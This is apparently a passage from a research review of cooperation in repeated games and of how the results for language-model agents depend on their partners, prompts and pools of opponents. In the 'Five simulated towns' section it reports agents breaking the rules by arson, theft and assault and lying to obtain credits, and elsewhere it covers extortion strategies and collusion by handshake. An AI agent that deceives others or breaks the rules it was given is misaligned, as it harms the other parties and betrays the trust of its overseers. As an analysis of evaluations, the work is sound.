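
Tit for two tats also ties with tit for tat, but it outscores tit for tat as long as a few players still use suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. Tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat take turns defecting and earn 25 points each over ten rounds. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and earns 27.

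Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *Tit for Tattling* (2022), a construction like the one that defeats tit for tat exists for every pure strategy.

Instability of this kind can undermine cooperation even when it begins with drift between equally cooperative strategies, as García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Always cooperate can spread through a tit for tat population by luck, because selection doesn't oppose it. Once unconditional cooperators exceed four ninths of the population, the threshold calculated earlier for ten-round games, a newly arrived defector outscores everyone else and defection spreads. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because always defect could not have invaded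 if always cooperate had not spread first.

Cooperation can return in the same way. Suspicious tit for tat plays exactly like always defect in a population of defectors, so it can spread there by luck. A strategy might then appear that cooperates for two rounds before copying its opponent. Over ten rounds, it earns 27 points against suspicious tit for tat and 8 against always defect, while the defecting players earn 10 against one another. It can spread once suspicious tit for tat exceeds 2/19 (about 11%) of the population. In this example, restoring cooperation takes much less drift than undermining it, though both also require the right new strategy to appear at the right time.

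García and van Veelen report a theorem that, if the game is likely enough to continue, such a route exists out of every Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by switching alone. They also simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players whose strategies could become arbitrarily complex. The populations moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies can't prevent these cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on the kinds of new strategies that appear.

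Short simulations can miss a later collapse of cooperation. García and van Veelen describe experiments by Fogel in which cooperation emerged. Most ran for 200 generations, and they ended too early to show whether cooperation would last. Lindgren ran simulations for up to 90,000 generations and found that cooperation rose and fell in cycles. A benchmark that evolves a population for a few generations and reports its final cooperation rate may be measuring one point in such a cycle.

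These invasions depend on ties, which mistakes can break. If moves occasionally go wrong, tit for tat and always cooperate no longer play identically. In Sugden's proof about contrite tit for tat, described earlier, departing from the established rule lowers a player's payoff when slips are rare. The results for error-free games therefore don't show that every population of agents must cycle, and a real population may also change too slowly for drift to matter.

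### Winning every match and losing the population

In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered a class of strategies, which they called zero-determinant strategies, that seemed to give one player remarkable control over the other. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* summarises how a player who reacts only to the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does.

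An extortionate version takes a fixed multiple of the other player's gains. One example with the usual payoffs cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the opponent has exploited it and 7/26 after it has exploited the opponent. It never cooperates after mutual defection. In a long match, this guarantees that

own payoff − 1 = 3 · (opponent's payoff − 1)

The extortioner averages 3.73 points a round against an unconditional cooperator, which averages 1.91. The opponent can't do better by retaliating, because anything that lowers the extortioner's payoff also lowers the opponent's. A player trying only to maximize its own score should therefore cooperate.

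Two extortioners earn only 1 point a round against each other, the same as two players who always defect. Each player's gain above 1 point must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Tit for tat keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal, so an extortioner earns only 1 point a round against it too.

This limits extortion even in a population of easy targets. If the only other players are unconditional cooperators, extortioners earn more than the cooperators while extortioners are rare. Once extortioners make up more than 44% of the population, they meet one another so often that the cooperators earn more. The extortioners never take over, although they win every match against a cooperator.

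Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection favours generous zero-determinant strategies over extortionate ones. A generous strategy uses the payoff for mutual cooperation, rather than mutual defection, as the baseline for both players' payoffs. If cooperation breaks down, both players lose, but the generous player loses more. In simulations with 100 players, populations that started with extortionate strategies evolved towards generous ones.

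Generosity must have a limit, however. In a population of 100, Stewart and Plotkin's condition is that an opponent who departs from mutual cooperation must lose at least 51% as much as the generous player does. Strategies that meet the condition are robust, meaning that no single newcomer has a better chance of replacing them than it would if selection played no role. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all strategies that depend on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust strategies as chance would predict. That comparison adjusts for how small this group of strategies is, so it doesn't mean populations spent most of their time there.

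A robust strategy can still be replaced by a neutral newcomer through luck, so robustness is consistent with the instability described earlier. Changes in the payoffs can also undo cooperation. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) predicts that cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma collapses in populations where the payoffs evolve together with the strategies.

Extortion can succeed if extortioners treat one another differently from other opponents. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Adami and Hintze showed that zero-determinant strategies generally evolve into less coercive ones, but can be stable if they recognise one another. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues also found that recognition helped.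 Among 164 strategies in the Moran process, those that best resisted invasion used handshakes, which are opening moves by which copies recognise each other. Such a strategy can look cooperative when it plays copies of itself but hostile when it plays other strategies.

Extortion also did well against people. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), computer players with extortionate strategies earned significantly more than those with generous ones, and half of the extortioners earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The human players cooperated as much with the extortioners as with the generous players, and gradually gave in to extortion. This is consistent with Stewart and Plotkin's results, because the extortioners never played one another. A benchmark with opponents that learn to give in could therefore reward an agent that would do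 badly once others copied it.

### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues used the Moran process to study selection among strategies written by two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar later extended this experiment, using the same three attitudes and prompt styles. Each of the 12 players in a population had an attitude and drew a new strategy of that attitude for every match. Selection therefore acted on the instruction to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, not on individual programs.

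When the three attitudes started with four players each, aggressive players took over in 14% of ChatGPT-4o's runs and 4% of Claude's under the default prompt, compared with the 33% expected if selection were neutral. When eight players started out aggressive, the rates rose to 66% and 36%, compared with an expected 67%.

ChatGPT-4o's 66% is almost exactly what luck alone would produce. Under the payoff table, an aggressive player in the starting population could expect to average 1.943 points a round over its 11 matches and a cooperative player 1.944, so selection initially favoured neither.

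An attitude can take over in most runs even when it earns less than its rivals. With 10% noise, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned less than its cooperative ones against all three kinds of opponent. In a population of 12 with eight aggressive players, a cooperative player could expect to earn about 10% more than an aggressive one. Aggression still took over in 59% of runs, because a 10% advantage is often too small to overcome such a large initial majority in a population this small.

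Zúñiga Bolívar's extension to newer models used 500 runs for each condition. The table shows how often aggression took over from each of the four starting conditions. In the refine style, the model criticised and rewrote its own strategy, and in the prose style, the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation:

| Model and prompt style | Balanced start, no noise | Balanced start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
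|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neutral expectation* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prose | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refine | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refine | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
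| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prose | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, refine | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, prose | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, refine | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the strategies under the default prompt, aggressive takeovers rose from 2% in a balanced population without noise to 60% in a population with both an aggressive majority and noise. The aggressive majority alone raised the rate to 12%, and noise alone raised it to 24%. Even at 60%, aggressive strategies took over less often than their starting share would predict, so selection still worked against them, but much more weakly than in the balanced population without noise.

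With the prose prompt, an aggressive majority and noise, aggression took over in 77% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs, 10 percentage points above the neutral expectation of 67%. The standard error for 500 runs is about 2 points, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's 73% under the refine prompt is also clearly above 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70% under the prose prompt is only 3 points above it, which could easily be luck.

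Testing from a single starting condition can also miss differences between generations of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost identical results from a balanced start without noise, at 4% and 2%. With an aggressive majority, Sonnet 4.6 did better than 3.5 Sonnet without noise (12% against 36%) but worse with noise (60% against 41%). Different models had translated the two sets of strategies into code, so the translation may explain some of these differences.

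Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations when populations started balanced and there was no noise. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cooperative and neutral strategies mostly cooperated with each other and earned nearly the same, so random drift largely decided which of them won. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the default prompt, each took over in 49% of runs.

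*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) confirmed that such counts are fragile. It repeated the test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate every strategy into code. Cooperation was the most common winner in 6 of 12 combinations. When DeepSeek V4 translated a random tenth of the strategies instead, the count rose to 9, but the share of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 points. With noise and an aggressive majority, 6 of the 12 combinations exceeded the neutral expectation, and GLM-5.1 reached 80% under the prose prompt.

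### Selection in larger groups

Cooperation is easier to protect in two-player games, because a player can retaliate against the opponent who defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied group games in which players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude. A population of 512 simulated users then copied one another's choice of model and attitude for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes.

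The three games were a public goods game, a collective risk game in which at least half of the group had to contribute to avert a disaster, and a shared resource that shrank if players took too much. The results depended heavily on group size:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
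| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Without selection, the expected share of collective users is 50%, since the random changes favoured neither attitude. In groups of 64, selection favoured selfish users in all three games. In groups of 4, it clearly favoured them only in the first two.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance groupings of cooperators. If 40% of users are collective, a collective user in a group of 4 has a 6% chance of meeting only other collective users, but in a group of 64 the chance is practically zero. Successful groups of cooperators can therefore spread their attitude only when groups are small.

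But group size also changed the incentives. The public goods game doubled the group's contributions and split the total evenly, so a contributor got back 50% of each contribution in a group of 4 but 3% in a group of 64. Contributors therefore lost almost twice as much of each contribution in the larger group, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this weaker incentive from the effect of mixing more users together.

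The attitude labels also don't fully predict behaviour. In small groups sharing a resource, Gemini strategies labelled selfish made up 41% of the population, yet welfare was 91%. These strategies cooperated enough to keep the resource from running out.

GPT-5.4 Mini's results depended heavily on the test. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, its aggressive strategies competed only with other GPT-5.4 Mini strategies in a game between pairs, and they did badly in most populations. In the collective risk game with groups of 64, its selfish strategies competed with strategies from two other models and made up 80% of the final population. Opponents in that game couldn't single them out for retaliation.

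### Different results from the same starting rules

Populations can end up in very different states even with the same model, rules and prompt. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* with three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In each round of their game, one player in each pair could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. Players never met the same partner again, but donors saw some of their partner's recent record, so a reputation for generosity could lead later partners to give more.

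Each population had 12 agents, all running on the same model. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran each model five times.

Cooperation developed in three of the Claude runs and failed in the other two. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may need to start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to grow.

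Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold. Even if initial generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would be the three most generous ones a tenth of the time. The runs are much better evidence that results vary, since a single run could have either succeeded or failed. A Claude run cost $10.21, so 100 runs would have cost about $1,000.

The new agents also changed the strategies they read, possibly in a consistent direction. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Some of the rise or fall in cooperation may therefore have come from how each model rewrote strategies rather than from selection. To separate the two effects, Vallinder and Hughes propose comparing the strategies of new agents while the rest of the population stays fixed.

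## Language model agents with different partners

When selection changes a population, the agents and their partners change together. To isolate the effect of partners, researchers can give the same model the same prompt and change only the other players. In these experiments, language models often behaved differently with different partners, and changing the partners sometimes affected their behavior far more than changing the stakes. Even a model that behaved the same way in two groups could earn ten times as much in one as in the other.

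Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games of the threshold game from the first section. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to raise 120 units together, with each player giving 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If they fall short, they risk losing everything they kept. The researchers tested Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, choosing models that companies might deploy in large numbers rather than the strongest available. The models played 1,450 games in self-play, 1,000 with scripted partners and 1,500 in groups that combined two models.

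### Self-play at different levels of risk

Reaching the target is worth the cost only when the risk of catastrophe is above 50%. People responded to the risk in an earlier experiment with the same rules, where half of the groups met the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

Four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at low positive risk as at high risk, with averages differing by at most 0.2 units. Grok 4.20 contributed more at 90% risk than at 10%, but the difference mostly disappeared when Huynh and colleagues ran the same prompt again.

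Strong risk aversion could explain some of this. At 10% risk, a player who contributes nothing in a group that misses the target keeps an expected 36 units, while a player who contributes an equal share of the target keeps 20 for certain. A player who badly wants to avoid ending with nothing might prefer the 20. But risk aversion can't explain contributions at zero risk, where every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed.

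Telling the models to care only about their own cash payoff removed most of the zero-risk contributions, but most models remained insensitive to the size of the risk. At 10% risk, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each contributed about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10% risk (7.7 units) and an equal share at 90% (20.1 units).

The models often answered questions about the game better than they played it. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked them whether contributing an equal share and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount.

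Qwen3-235B's players nearly always contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, but 95% of them contributed nothing in the last. Its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games, although all 110 would have succeeded if every player had repeated its ninth-round move. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 0% to 100%, but its expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 units per player because the players contributed far too much.

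### Scripted partners

Self-play can't show whether a model is responding to its partners or following a fixed plan, since the partners do the same thing. Huynh and colleagues therefore put one model in a group with five scripted players who always contributed 0, always contributed 2 or always contributed 4. The model saw their moves but didn't know that they were following a script. The table shows the average number of units that one player contributed over a whole game:

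| Model | Self-play, 10% risk | Self-play, 90% risk | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.0 | 19.8 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.4 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

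GPT-5.6 Luna contributed more than four times as much with partners who gave 2 units as with partners who gave 4, but the same amount at low and high risk. For every model except Grok 4.20, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with partner type. For a player who always chose the most profitable response, risk would have explained half of the variation.

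Responding to partners didn't mean responding well. When the partners always gave 0, the group couldn't reach the target, and when they always gave 4, it reached the target without help. In both cases the best reply was to contribute nothing, and no model did so in any game. The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, all of them cases where the best reply was an equal share. (A fourth type of partner copied the group's average, which in practice meant always giving 2.)

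A model that doesn't know its partners has a reason to contribute early on, while it learns how they play. That reason disappears once the group has reached the target or can no longer reach it. With partners who always gave 4, Grok 4.20 contributed another 16.2 units after the group had reached the target, and Qwen3-235B another 8.1. With partners who always gave 0, they contributed 11.1 and 12.1 units after success had become impossible. The other three models stopped almost completely. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the waste. A benchmark that counted every contribution as cooperation would still have rewarded these wasted contributions.

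Grok 4.20's contributions depended mainly on its own first move, which it made before seeing its partners' moves. It opened with 4 units in 103 of 200 scripted games and with 2 in the rest, then mostly repeated that amount. The first move explained 74% of the variation in its contributions, compared with 2% for the type of partner.

### One unreliable partner

In the mixed groups, a single different player could decide the outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target in self-play. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games:

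| Model | Successes with six copies | Successes with five copies and one Qwen3-235B | Successes with one copy and five Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

If everyone contributes 2 units a round, the group has 108 units before the last round and needs all six players to contribute again. If one player skips the last round, the group ends with 118 units and falls short. In mixed groups that had exactly 108 units before the last round, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92% of its decisions and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1%.

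Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 coped with the same partner because they contributed more than the target required. In self-play the surplus is wasted, which puts Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly behind Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 90% risk, with an expected 18.9 units per player compared with 20. With one Qwen3-235B player in the group, the remaining Claude players still had an expected 18.6 units each, while the Gemini players had 9.2.

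The better partner therefore depends on which other model is in the group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 both succeeded in every self-play game at the risk levels used for mixed groups. In groups shared with GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged over all ways of dividing the six places between the two models, Gemini succeeded in 137 of 150 games and Claude in 110. In groups shared with Qwen3-235B, Gemini succeeded in 13 and Claude in 109. If a benchmark used only GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-235B as partners, Gemini would rank first if fewer than about 22% of the groups contained Qwen3-235B, and Claude would rank first above that.

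Mixed groups that included Qwen3-235B failed mostly because of its last move. Of the 323 such groups that missed the target, 298 would have reached it if every Qwen3-235B player that contributed nothing in the last round had contributed 2 units. This result is calculated rather than tested in an experiment, but no other player could have reacted to a change in the last round.

Generous partners had the opposite effect on most models. With five Grok 4.20 players in the group, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units on average, compared with 19.1 when its five partners were copies of another model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 14.6 instead of 19.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 16.1 instead of 21.2. The last two mainly stopped contributing after the group reached the target, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only with very generous partners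 would conclude that it tends to free-ride.

### Selection in populations of 6 and 30

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. They combined the payoffs from the mixed groups with the pairwise copying rule described in the previous section, and assumed that new models enter so rarely that the population usually consists of one model. The percentage after each model's name is the share of time for which it makes up the whole population:

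| Risk | Favoured model, population of 6 | Group success | Favoured model, population of 30 | Group success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen3-235B (89%) | 9% | Qwen3-235B (100%) | 0% |
| 50% | Qwen3-235B (66%) | 28% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | 100% |
| 90% | Qwen3-235B (47%) | 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | 100% |

Picking one of the five models at random would give a success rate of about 75% at each risk level, so selection in the small population made groups much less successful.

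The payoffs at 90% risk show why population size matters. In a group of five Gemini players and one Qwen3-235B player, the Qwen player has an expected payoff of 9.5 units and each Gemini player 9.2. In a population of six, this is the only group, so Qwen3-235B earns more and tends to spread, even though adding it cuts everyone's payoff by more than half.

In a population of 30 with one Qwen3-235B agent and random groups, the Qwen agent's expected payoff is still 9.5 units. A Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent has only a 5 in 29 chance of sharing a group with the Qwen agent and otherwise earns 20, for an average of 18.1. Gemini is now far ahead because most of its copies never meet the Qwen agent, which causes the failures. Gemini overtakes Qwen once the population reaches seven or eight agents.

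When Huynh and colleagues resampled their games, the favoured models stayed the same in at least 93% of the checks. The favoured models changed when selection was much weaker or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models. The result also depends on the prompt's wording, which changed the share of Qwen3-235B players that skipped the last round in self-play from 41% to as much as 100%.

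### A small model among larger ones

Partners can matter just as much in two-player games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four older open-weight models in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt asked only for a move, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of self-play, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

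The larger models also cooperated fully whenever they were paired with one another, but every pairing with Llama-3-8B ended in mutual defection. In those pairings, the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average, judging by the distances from constant defection that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report. Llama-3-70B's cooperation rate would be about 75% in a pool with equal shares of the four models, but below 15% if Llama-3-8B made up 90% of the pool.

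Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the small model's defection "contagious", which implies that the larger models would go on to defect against other partners. The experiment didn't test this. The pairings rule out unconditional cooperation, which self-play could not, but the results fit both tit for tat and grim trigger. They don't show whether the larger models would have forgiven a partner who returned to cooperation, because Llama-3-8B almost never did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 didn't forgive its partner and defected permanently after a single defection.

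The collapse also depended on how the prompt presented the game. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos presented it as a neutral task, rescaled the payoffs and renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", self-play cooperation fell to 52% for Llama-3-70B, 36% for Qwen2.5-32B and 47% for Qwen2.5-72B. For Llama-3-8B, which had undermined cooperation under the earlier prompt, it rose to 72%, the highest of the four, though results varied widely between runs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also changed the results. Llama-3-70B then defected almost constantly, even against a copy of itself.

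### Five simulated towns

Games of ten or fifty rounds leave out most of what agents might do to one another in practice. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, write, vote on laws and trade the credits they needed to stay alive. They could also punch one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

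Four of the towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. Akkil and colleagues picked these models partly for their low cost. The fifth town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Gemini agents and three Grok agents. All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, three survived in the mixed town, and none survived in the other two. The table shows violations as a share of each model's actions:

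| Model | In a town of its own copies | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |

A Claude agent named Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues present this as evidence that a model's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

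Kade's numbers are too small to support that conclusion. An agent that committed violations at the mixed town's rate would still get through 1,826 actions without one about 26% of the time. The three violations also weren't independent, because they all came from one episode on day 10, after a Gemini agent named Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. The threat shouldn't count under the study's definition of a violation, which covers punches, thefts and arson. If one such episode were equally likely to start at any of Kade's 5,948 actions, it would fall in the mixed town 69% of the time.

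Including the other Claude agents gives a better comparison. The two in the mixed town committed the same three violations between them in 8,168 actions, and the ten in the all-Claude town committed none. Akkil and colleagues don't give a total number of actions for the all-Claude town, but if its other agents were as active as Kade, the ten took about 18,000 actions altogether. If the three violations were independent, they would all fall in the mixed town by chance about 3% of the time, which looks like reasonable evidence of a difference. If they were all part of a single episode, that chance would be 31%, too high for the result to be reasonable evidence of a difference.

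Even if the difference is real, Kade's norms may not have changed. Nobody in the all-Claude town committed arson, so an agent that retaliates only after severe provocation would have had no violations there and a few in the mixed town. To separate retaliation from a change in norms, researchers could add a scripted arsonist to an otherwise all-Claude town, or move Kade back among Claude agents after the fires and see whether it stole from them.

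The Grok result is much larger. At the Grok town's rate, the Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. Luck couldn't explain that gap if each action were independent, but violations in the Grok town came in chains, with one punch leading to another and then to threats and theft, so there were far fewer independent events than violations. The Grok agents in the mixed town also had only three of the ten roles.

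The Claude agents looked better on at least one measure, deception, in the mixed town than in the all-Claude town. In the all-Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 false claims by agents who asked others for credits and said they had none. In the mixed town, they confirmed no deception by either Claude agent, compared with about eight cases expected at the all-Claude town's rate per action. But they counted a claim once for each agent who heard it, and the 18 claims came from about six episodes at most.

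Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times and found the same general pattern, but the figures compared here all come from a single representative run of each version. Agents in a town influence one another for 15 days, so the thousands of actions in a run are closer to one observation than to thousands of independent ones. Publishing the violation counts for every run would show how much the counts vary by chance.

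### What agents are told about their partners

A benchmark can also change an agent's behaviour by changing what the agent believes about its partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, as Tewolde and colleagues had found earlier in one-round games.

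Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B all defected every time at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated every time at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, and went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers for each model at each level, so small differences mean little.

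A selfish player could use such a score to decide whether to cooperate. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability *s* and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs, cooperating earns an expected 3*s* points and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when *s* is above one third. If the partner instead makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, defecting earns an expected *s* + 5(1 − *s*) points, and cooperation is better only when *s* is above five sevenths, or about 71%. The models' written reasoning contained both assumptions, the first more often.

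This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory allows it because the theory treats a choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, so it recommends defection however similar the players are. GPT-5.4 mini often reasoned causally, so it may have understood the score even when it defected.

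The models were less sensitive to where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told them the score was based on one of ten tests, including exam questions, moral dilemmas and two controls that compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the random scores as meaningless, though they still sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the random score rose.

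Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores and had the five models play one another. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores measured agreement on moral dilemmas, but they defected almost every time when the scores measured agreement on a very difficult exam. The models, partners and payoffs were the same in both cases, so a paper that reports a cooperation rate needs to include the exact text that the agents received about one another.

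Agents can also change their play when they know their partners will change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, shuffling partners roughly halved human cooperation. Among the language models, it lowered Gemma's cooperation rate from 93% to 88% but raised Phi's from 28% to 50%.

### Models with fixed defaults

Some models behave much the same in every condition, which limits how much the opponent pool can change their cooperation rates. The Qwen model in the shuffling experiment always cooperated, GPT-5.4 mini defected regardless of the similarity score, and Grok 4.20 contributed between 30 and 33 units on average with each type of scripted partner. If a developer showed that a model behaves this consistently across a wide range of partners, the model's cooperation rate with one pool would be a good guide to its rate with another.

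A model that contributes the same amount when the stakes change may still contribute a different amount when its partners or the prompt change. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20 units at every level of risk in self-play but only 10.9 with partners who always gave 4. Grok 4.20 hardly reacted to its partners, but one rewording of the prompt lowered its self-play contributions from about 35 units to 21.

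Copies of one model can also behave more alike than other partners would. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours in a network. Cooperation differed widely among the nine open-weight models tested, and the researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation rate was closest to the human one. On a grid where most players had four neighbours, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the model. An agent tested in the model's population would have met far fewer very cooperative or very uncooperative partners than one tested in the human population.

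The opponent pool affects a model's payoff even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. At 90% risk in the threshold game, a Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player contributed 20 units both in a group of its own copies and in a group with five Qwen3-235B players. Its expected payoff was 20 units in the first group and 2 in the second.

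## Opponents known in advance and opponents held back

A developer who knows the opponent pool in advance can raise an agent's score without making the agent better at dealing with other partners. The usual remedy is to test with held-out opponents, which the developer could not see or train against. Two large contests have tried this, and both ran into other problems.

### How Southampton won in 2004

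In 2004, researchers marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work with new tournaments that let each entrant submit several programs. A team from the University of Southampton used this rule to fill much of the pool with its own entries. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe the method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*. Each program opened every match with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a code, and used its opponent's opening moves to identify it as an ordinary team member, the team's leader or an outsider. Ordinary members defected against outsiders but cooperated with one another and with their leader, which defected against them. In a 200-round match against an ordinary member, a leader could earn nearly 1,000 points, while an outsider earned about 200.

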